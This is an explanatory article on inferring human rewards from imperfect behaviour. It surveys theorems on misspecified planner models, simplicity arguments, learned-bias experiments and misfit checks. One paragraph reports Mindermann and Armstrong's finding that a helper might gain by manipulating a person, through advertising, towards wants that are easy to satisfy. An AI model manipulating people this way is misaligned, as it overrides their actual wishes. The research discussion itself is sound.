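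Transition probabilities have a similar effect. In an example similar to one in Skalse and Abate, a woman who steps east on ice moves straight east, north-east or south-east with equal probability. She may value each of these moves at 1, or value going straight at −1 and each diagonal at 2. The average is 1 either way, so she behaves the same on ice. On dry ground, she wants to go east only if she has the first set of values.

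A slight error in the assumed probabilities is enough to make the inferred rewards wrong. Suppose a step is worth 1 to a person whether or not she slips, and she slips 9 per cent of the time, but the observer assumes 10 per cent. Values of 200 for slipping and −21.1 for staying upright would also explain her behaviour, because they average about 1 at the assumed rate. At the true rate, they would make the step worth −1.2. The observer can exclude this explanation by assuming that rewards depend only on the state and the action, but other explanations of this kind remain because potential shaping also involves the transition probabilities.

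Skalse and Abate also show that no continuous model can guarantee a good ranking if the policy differs slightly from what the model predicts. With $\beta = 1$, a woman who values the café 0.01 more than the library goes there 50.25 per cent of the time, and one who values it 0.01 less goes there 49.75 per cent of the time. An observer who confuses the two women gets the ranking backwards. Requiring a minimum size for rewards doesn't help, because the two places could both be worth about 10 and still differ by 0.01. The mistake reduces her reward by only 0.01 per visit, but the distance is large because it measures that loss as a share of what is at stake, which is also very small.

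### Why both results are right

The theorems make different assumptions about what the observer already knows. If it knows the effort of the chore, it has only one number left to infer, and a discount factor of 0.91 leads to a small error. If it knows neither the effort nor the benefit, it can raise both together without changing the fit. The curve is then flat in that direction, $c$ is zero and the positive theorem doesn't apply. To study misspecification separately from ambiguity, Hong and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that exactly one set of parameters fits best. Skalse and Abate object that this assumption is false in most real problems, and that Hong and colleagues leave open whether strong log-concavity usually holds.

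They also object to measuring the distance between parameters. If nothing else has value, rewards of 1 and 100 for the café lead to the same decisions despite being far apart, while the much closer rewards of 0.01 and −0.01 lead to opposite decisions. For a helper in a new situation, the ranking is usually the more relevant standard, provided the helper's evaluation also considers how bad the consequences of a wrong ranking would be.

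The negative theorems are worst-case results, so a single badly inferred reward function, however implausible, is enough to show that a model isn't robust. Skalse and Abate acknowledge in the 2023 paper that restricting the possible rewards could remove these counterexamples. For example, if only one transition in the environment has a reward, the discount factor doesn't affect which policy is best. Their framework also allows for probabilities. Suppose the true reward function has a 95 per cent chance of belonging to some plausible set, and the observer chooses from that set whenever it can. If the model is robust within the set, the inferred reward is close enough at least 95 per cent of the time.

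### What a bias catalogue can assume

Evans and colleagues' restaurant model has a few utilities in a bounded range, so its rewards are more like those in the positive theorem. Bounds limit the effect of an error in the human model. In the chore example, if the observer considers only benefits up to 50, an error of 0.01 in the discount factor changes the chore's value by at most 0.5, which is too little to reverse the advice.

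The other assumptions are less realistic. A catalogue with several planners can easily violate log-concavity. In the simplified restaurant example, the stop for doughnuts fits two separate ranges for the café's value, one for a naive planner and a lower one for a consistent planner with a false belief. A small change in the model can move the best estimate from one range to the other. The positive theorem is more useful for a single type of planner whose choices are somewhat noisy, in a task where every unknown utility affects what she does.

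A good fit to behaviour doesn't show that the divergence in the theorem is small. The gym-goer who misjudged the effort of a workout got a benefit of 10 from exercise, but a naive planner with a benefit of about 30 fitted her behaviour perfectly. The theorem compares her with a naive planner whose benefit is 10. With $\beta = 1$, that planner buys a membership 27 per cent of the time, while she initially buys one 98 per cent of the time, a divergence of about 1.2. An observer can't calculate this figure without knowing her true reward. It could estimate the divergence in tasks with known goals, like those in Reddy and colleagues' experiments, but would then have to assume that she plans the same way elsewhere.

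The theorem about wrong discount factors doesn't cover the catalogue's hyperbolic planners, which Skalse and Abate left to future work in their longer 2024 paper. But the same paper shows that if two reward functions produce the same behaviour, no observer can guarantee an error of less than half the distance between them. Because Ann and Beth from the gym behave identically, any observer must give the same answer for both, even though they need different advice. A more accurate model of them can't remove this part of the error.

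### Later extensions

*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) cites both groups' work as a reason to learn reward inference from examples. It credits Skalse and Abate with showing that an incorrect model almost always produces an incorrect reward. This summary is fair only if "incorrect" means failing to guarantee the right answer for every possible reward function. The theorems do not show how often a slightly wrong model leads to a serious mistake about an ordinary person.

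Watching people in several environments may help more than refining the model of their behaviour in one. Rawat and Rust describe a 2022 proof that an inferred reward can work in new environments even if the observer hasn't identified it completely, as long as the observed environments differ enough in their transition probabilities.

In November 2026, *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* extended this approach to imperfect demonstrators. The demonstrator's behaviour doesn't have to match her true reward exactly, as long as some nearby reward explains it. Acting on the inferred reward then works about as well in new environments as the demonstrator would, apart from an error that shrinks with more data. The analysis excludes perfectly consistent demonstrators, because the method needs some randomness in their choices to identify the reward.

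This result applies better to someone who is slightly mistaken about the aim of a task than to someone like Ann. An observer who assumes that Ann doesn't discount can explain her behaviour at the gym only by giving exercise a total value of −1, although its true value to her is 14. If the benefits arrive one step later, the total has to be −6. No single reward near her true one explains her behaviour in both cases.

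## Learning the bias from data instead of listing it

Every method so far relies on someone to write down how people plan badly. The list may leave out a bias that matters, and even a slightly wrong description of a bias can lead the observer to infer the wrong reward. An observer with plenty of behavioural data might instead try to learn both the planner and the reward function from the data. But it sees only the behaviour that the two produce together, and many other combinations of planner and reward function would produce the same behaviour.

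### Four explanations of one walk

Suppose the woman on the street always walks to the café. The table gives four accounts of her, each made up of a planner and a reward function.

| How she plans | What she wants | What a helper would do |
|---|---|---|
| She picks the best action | Coffee | Take her to the café |
| She picks the worst action | To stay away from the café | Take her to the library |
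| She walks to the café whatever she wants | Nothing | Anything |
| She thinks only about her next step | To take exactly the steps she takes | Leave her alone |

All four predict every step correctly. Mindermann and Armstrong (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that such alternatives always exist, because for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function. The proof is short, since a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces the observed behaviour will fit.

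This ambiguity is harder to resolve than the one between Ann and Beth at the gym. In that case, the observer knew how both women planned and could tell them apart by watching what they did when the benefits of exercise arrived later. Mindermann and Armstrong assume that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, so watching her in another environment adds no information. Asking her doesn't help either, because saying she wants coffee is also behaviour, and someone who always acts against her own wishes might say the same thing.

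A helper who knows nothing about the reward function can't avoid the risk of a large loss. Suppose the café is worth 1 to the woman and the library −1, or the other way round. A helper who picks one of them may leave her 2 units worse off than if he had picked the other. Tossing a coin reduces the expected loss to 1, and no strategy guarantees less. Mindermann and Armstrong apply a general result of this kind, which shows that for any strategy, some reward function makes the loss at least half the largest possible loss.

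The ambiguity also makes it hard to tell helping from manipulating. Suppose a woman buys a product after seeing a manipulative advertisement. She may want the product, or the advertisement may have made her act against her wishes, and both explanations can fit everything she does, whether or not she sees the advertisement. In an appendix, Mindermann and Armstrong show that a helper that assigns even a small probability to the first explanation may gain by manipulating her, because it can steer her towards wants that are easy to satisfy.

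### Why simplicity doesn't settle it

Scientists often choose between theories that fit the data equally well by preferring the simpler one. Mindermann and Armstrong measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, written $K(x)$, which is the length of the shortest computer program that outputs $x$. If $\pi$ is the woman's behaviour, $(p,R)$ is any planner and reward function that fit it, and $(p_\pi,0)$ is the woman who wants nothing and acts from habit, then

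$$K(\pi)\le K(p,R)+c,\qquad K(p_\pi,0)\le K(\pi)+c$$

for some small constant $c$. The first inequality holds because running the planner on the reward function produces her behaviour. The second holds because the account based on habit needs only a description of her behaviour and a few extra bits for "do this and want nothing". Together they imply that no account of her can be much simpler than the one based on habit. The argument assumes a reasonable programming language, since someone could design a language in which the correct account is a single symbol.

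Suppose the observer halves an account's prior probability for each extra bit of length. The shortest description of her behaviour takes a million bits, and the account based on habit takes 20 more. If the sensible account, with recognisable goals and mistakes, takes 120 bits more than the shortest description, the observer favours habit by a factor of about $10^{30}$. But if the sensible account is itself the shortest description, the observer favours it over habit by a factor of about a million.

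Mindermann and Armstrong only conjecture that the sensible account is longer. One of their reasons is that human biases are intricate. For instance, looking at the last digits of their social security number changes the prices people offer for goods, and this effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. But any program that reproduces people's behaviour has to include such details, so they don't show that the sensible account is longer than the others.

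A better reason is that the sensible account has to classify some behaviour as mistaken. It must treat paying more because of an irrelevant number as an error, and paying more for better chocolate as a preference. Behaviour alone doesn't determine which is which, and people's judgments vary between cultures and even with the order of questions. Still, extra information doesn't always require a longer program. The laws of physics also cover experiments nobody has run, yet they are much shorter than a list of everything that has happened.

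Even if the sensible account is the shortest, reversing both the reward and the planner gives another of about the same length. We can describe the woman as maximising a reward of −1 per step until she reaches the café, or as minimising a reward of +1 per step. The second description may even be slightly shorter. An observer who used it would conclude that she wants the longest possible walk and is very bad at getting it.

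Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't help much. According to the appendix, the account based on habit does just as well under measures that also count running time, because following a habit is quick. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude the simplest wrong accounts, but not ones that explain half of a person's behaviour by habit and the other half by a wish to do exactly what she does.

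Looking at how she reaches a decision might help. In another example from the appendix, Alice has a very strong poker hand, but Bob has been betting as if his were even better. She calls his bet. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and have judged from his confidence that he will win. These opposite goals lead to the same action. If Alice were a computer program and we knew what its variables stood for, we could check whether it calculates her chances from the cards or from Bob's confidence. For a human Alice, we would need to know what the signals in her brain stood for.

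### The error model is the hard part

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, made a related argument earlier in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* (2015). He imagines an observer with unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The observer only has to find a reasonable approximation to what the person wants, but Christiano considers even this problem wide open.

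This observer already predicts the person's behaviour perfectly, so the usual way to improve a model, making its predictions more accurate, cannot help. Acting on these predictions would only reproduce what she does, mistakes included. To do better, a helper needs to know which parts of her behaviour to keep, and only a model of her mistakes provides this. Christiano therefore calls the error model "the main affair".

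He doubts that a model of human imperfections is any easier to write than a complete model of human behaviour. Our decisions come from a mess of interacting processes, and there may be no good answer to what a perfect version of a person would do. The most principled answer to what the brain is optimising is probably reproductive success, which isn't what anyone means by a person's goals. He accepts that simple error models work in narrow domains, such as driving from one place to another, but expects them to fail for tasks like designing a city.

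Mindermann and Armstrong are less pessimistic, because people routinely judge each other's wishes and mistakes and often agree. Since the theorem applies to people too, they must share assumptions that they didn't learn from behaviour alone. Mindermann and Armstrong call these *normative assumptions* and hope that a few will be enough for an observer to learn the rest from data.

### A neural network as the planner

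Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested two such assumptions. Their observer's planner is a neural network that takes a map and a reward function and outputs the probability of each action. It is a *value iteration network*, whose layers imitate a standard planning method that repeatedly updates the value of each square from the values of its neighbours. The observer can fit the network's output to observed behaviour by adjusting the network when the rewards are known, or by adjusting the rewards while holding the network fixed.

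Both versions assume that the person plans in the same way on every map. They differ in how they rule out the mirror image:

- *Known rewards.* The observer knows what the person wanted on 7,000 maps and uses them to train the network. It then holds the network fixed and infers the rewards on another 1,000 maps. Reddy and colleagues used tasks with known goals in a similar way to learn what people think their actions do.
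- *A near-optimal start.* The observer knows none of the rewards on 8,000 maps. It first trains the network to imitate a perfect planner on 7,000 simulated maps, then adjusts the network and the rewards together to fit the person's behaviour. The network starts out competent, so it is unlikely to end up as a planner that always picks the worst action.

The maps were 14-by-14 grids with walls and seven squares that carried positive or negative rewards, and moves sometimes slipped sideways. There were six types of simulated people, five biased and one unbiased. Two of the biased types discounted hyperbolically, one naively and the other with foresight. Another planned only a short way ahead, one was overconfident that her moves would work, and one was underconfident. Each type had a noise-free version and a noisy Boltzmann version, for a total of twelve simulated people.

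The researchers scored each observer by planning perfectly with the rewards it inferred and measuring how much true reward this earned, as a share of the maximum. For comparison, they trained the same network on simulated perfect planners or simulated Boltzmann planners, then used it to infer rewards without adapting it to the person. They also tested an exact planning algorithm that assumed near-optimal behaviour. The table shows average scores for the six noise-free people, the six noisy ones and all twelve.

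| Observer's planner | Noise-free | Noisy | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network, learned from known rewards | 87% | 92% | 90% |
| Network, learned from a near-optimal start | 87% | 86% | 86% |
| Network, assumes perfect planning | 87% | 47% | 67% |
| Network, assumes Boltzmann planning | 75% | 85% | 80% |
| Exact algorithm, assumes near-optimal planning | 96% | 48% | 72% |

On average, the learned planners did better than the assumed ones. But for noise-free people, learning gave no advantage over a network that assumed perfect planning, and the exact algorithm did much better than either. With the noise-free naive discounter, the exact algorithm earned 96 per cent of the maximum reward, although it had no model of her bias. With the noisy naive discounter it earned only 48 per cent, while the network trained on known rewards earned 98.5 per cent. In these tests, ignoring noise reduced the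 reward far more than ignoring hyperbolic discounting did.

Using a network instead of the exact algorithm caused a large loss of reward. For the person with no bias and no noise, the exact algorithm earned 98.1 per cent of the maximum and the network trained on known rewards earned 86.9. The network with a near-optimal start earned 88.5 when it adjusted planner and rewards together, and 86.2 when it alternated between them. This may be partly because the network had only ten rounds of planning. Each round passes information about a reward to neighbouring squares, so the network can't fully take account of a reward more than about ten steps away. Shah told Filan (2020) in an interview that he thought ten rounds were too few for perfect planning. He also said that an observer who simply assumed the Boltzmann model wouldn't need the network and would do better without it. The gap between 92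 and 85 per cent for noisy people is therefore evidence that learning helps a network, but not that a learned network beats an exact Boltzmann planner.

Shah told Filan that the result depended mostly on whether the observer had found the square with the highest reward. This forgiving scoring may explain why the exact algorithm did so well with most of the noise-free people. Its lowest score among them, 87.5 per cent, was for the short-sighted planner, who may settle for a smaller reward nearby and never show where the best one is.

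### Better predictions, worse rewards

Shah and colleagues also tried adjusting the planner and the rewards together without the near-optimal start. The rewards this observer inferred were of little use on their own, earning it only 2.6 per cent of the maximum reward, about what random goals would earn on these maps. Combined with its planner, though, they gave the most accurate predictions of all. On new maps with the same rewards but different walls, the observer correctly predicted 69 per cent of actions on average, compared with 60 per cent for the network trained on known rewards.

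By contrast, the exact algorithm earned 98 per cent of the reward when the person had no bias and no noise, but it predicted only 26 per cent of her actions. Several actions are often equally good, which makes prediction hard for every method. Still, someone who chose the observer with the best predictions would have picked one of the worst at finding goals.

Shah had expected known rewards to help much more than starting from the assumption that the person plans near-optimally, because known rewards give the observer direct evidence about the person's mistakes. The difference averaged only three percentage points. The assumption was a good one for most of these simulated people, but it might help less with someone who planned very badly.

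It is also hard to find tasks where a real person's rewards are known. Filan suggested paying people in lottery tickets. If someone wants to win and follows standard expected-utility theory, two tickets are worth twice as much to her as one, whereas 200 dollars may not be worth twice as much as 100. This would give the observer some tasks with known rewards, but her mistakes there may differ from her mistakes elsewhere, since people probably have special rules of thumb for different kinds of task. Shah and colleagues acknowledge this problem.

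Filan also pointed out that many human biases concern what people believe about the world, while the observer in this study assumes that the person has the correct map. The network can learn a distorted idea of how moves work, as long as the distortion is the same everywhere, but it can't represent someone who wrongly thinks one particular shop is open. The study didn't include any real people.

By 2020 Shah had become doubtful about the project. He mostly agreed with Filan that a useful model mainly needs to give every action some probability and better actions more. The Boltzmann model does this, though he accepted that it goes wrong when people make systematic mistakes. He expected a helpful AI system to learn what people want mainly from other sources, such as reading, surveys and checking its plans with them.

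### Other modest assumptions

An observer can also make an assumption about the size of a person's mistakes without describing their form. Abdel Sadek and colleagues, for example, assume that a learner's average loss shrinks over time. This excludes the woman who always picks the worst action, because her average loss would never shrink. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and someone loses 10 units over 1,000 days by choosing the wrong lunch. An observer who always recommends what she chose the day before loses at most 11 units, and needs no model of how she learns. But the assumption also excludes the smoker who never quits, and anyone else whose bias is permanent.

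In an online discussion, Shah suggested two further assumptions, though he said both felt like hacks. The first is that people plan hierarchically, breaking large tasks into smaller ones, so one long record of behaviour contains many tasks that share a planner. The second is that people do as well as they can with limited mental resources, which would leave only the reward function to infer. Mindermann and Armstrong consider a version of the second assumption, in which biases are good shortcuts for the environments in which humans evolved. They object that it would be extremely hard to apply and that it treats people's goals as roughly the same as evolution's.

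### Extending the catalogue automatically

Software could also help to write the catalogue. *AutoToM* uses a language model to decide which unknowns to include when it answers a question about someone in a story. It begins with as few as possible, then considers adding others from a short menu that contains the person's goal, her belief, what she has observed and what she thinks about another person's mind. It rates each model $M$ by

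$$U(M)=-H\big(P(\text{answer}\mid\text{story},M)\big)-\alpha\,|M|$$

where $H$ is the *entropy* of the answer, a measure of how uncertain it is, $|M|$ is the number of unknowns and $\alpha$ is a penalty for each one. The program adds the unknown that raises this score most. When nothing on the menu helps enough, it looks one step further back in the story.

On five sets of test questions, the method answered 81 per cent correctly on average. GPT-4o, the language model it used, scored 63 per cent on its own. A version whose unknowns people had chosen by hand scored 83 per cent, so choosing them automatically lowered accuracy by only about two percentage points. The questions were about what fictional people wanted and believed, and they had correct answers, so the tests measured more than the prediction of actions. But the question writers decided the correct answers, and the menu contains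 no biases such as time inconsistency.

A more confident model also scores higher, whether or not it fits the person's behaviour. With the same number of unknowns, a model that assigns 95 per cent probability to the wrong answer scores −0.20, while one that assigns 60 per cent to the right answer scores −0.67, so the method would choose the first. The paper acknowledges that the method sometimes leaves out a relevant unknown and selects an inadequate model.

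A program could also search for planners that nobody has thought of. The paper on AutoToM describes work by Li, Fox and Goodman (2024) in which language models write statistical models as probabilistic programs, criticise them and revise them. Evans and colleagues' planners are also short probabilistic programs, so a similar search could edit them and keep the versions that best predict what people do. The search might find a missing bias, such as a habit of forgetting passwords. But it could equally keep a version in which people enjoy resetting their passwords, because both versions can predict the same behaviour.

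Networks trained on large records of behaviour have the same limitation. In Kim and colleagues' road-crossing and driving games, a network that only copied people predicted their actions better than either method that inferred rewards. Christiano expected ordinary progress in AI to produce good predictions of human behaviour, and asked what else a helper would need. A network that could reliably predict what Ann and Beth would do if the benefits of exercise came later would let an observer tell them apart without running the experiment. The observer would still have to assume that both were naive planners.

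### Noticing that nothing fits

An observer with an incomplete catalogue can still check whether its best explanation fits the data. In the earlier café example, a woman goes in on 70 of 100 mornings because a friend works there. The observer settles on a mild liking for coffee, which predicts 60 visits. If that explanation were right, the chance of 70 or more visits would be about one in 40, which is suspicious but not conclusive. If she went in on 700 of 1,000 mornings, the chance of at least that many visits would be less than one in a billion, and the observer should conclude that something is missing.

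The observer could also add a catch-all candidate to the list, which treats every frequency of visits as equally likely and implies nothing about her taste for coffee. If the catch-all and the mild liking start with equal probability, they are still about equally likely after 100 mornings. After 1,000, the catch-all is nearly 90 million times as likely. The observer can then predict that she will keep visiting on about 70 per cent of mornings, but its estimate of how much she likes coffee returns to where it started.

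A low estimate of $\beta$ can be another warning, as it could have been for the fixed-goal model in the maze study. It also reduces how much each action changes the observer's estimates.

These checks can't detect a wrong explanation that fits perfectly. The gym-goer who misjudged the effort of a workout bought a membership and went home, exactly as a naive planner who greatly enjoys exercise would. Assuming that the smoker is contented explains fourteen days of smoking with hardly any noise, so if that is wrong, the estimate of $\beta$ won't reveal it either. The same is true of all four accounts of the woman who walks to the café.

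An observer can also avoid committing to a single explanation. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026), the observer starts with a declared limit on how far a person's behaviour may fall short of the best, and keeps every reward function consistent with that limit. The method doesn't assign probabilities to the person's mistakes.

Suppose the observer knows that Ann paid 1 for her gym membership and that the effort of a workout counts as −16 for her, but not the value $E$ she places on the benefits. Without discounting, buying the membership and going home leaves her with −1. If $E$ is above 17, the best plan would have given her $E - 17$, so she falls short by $E - 16$. Otherwise, she falls short by 1, the wasted fee.

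| Declared limit on her shortfall | Values of $E$ that remain |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | none |
| 5 | up to 21 |
| 14 | up to 30 |

The set in the first row is empty, which shows the observer that the limit was too strict. The second row excludes Ann's true value of 30 without any sign of an error. The third includes 30, but also values below 16, for which she was right to go home once she had paid. The observer therefore knows that it can't yet advise her. A helper that has to act anyway must choose one value from the set. For this choice, the paper adapts an idea from Lazzati and Metelli, who choose a reward function from the centre of the set. If $E$ can't be negative, the midpoint of the last row is 15, and a helper that used it would tell Ann not to exercise.
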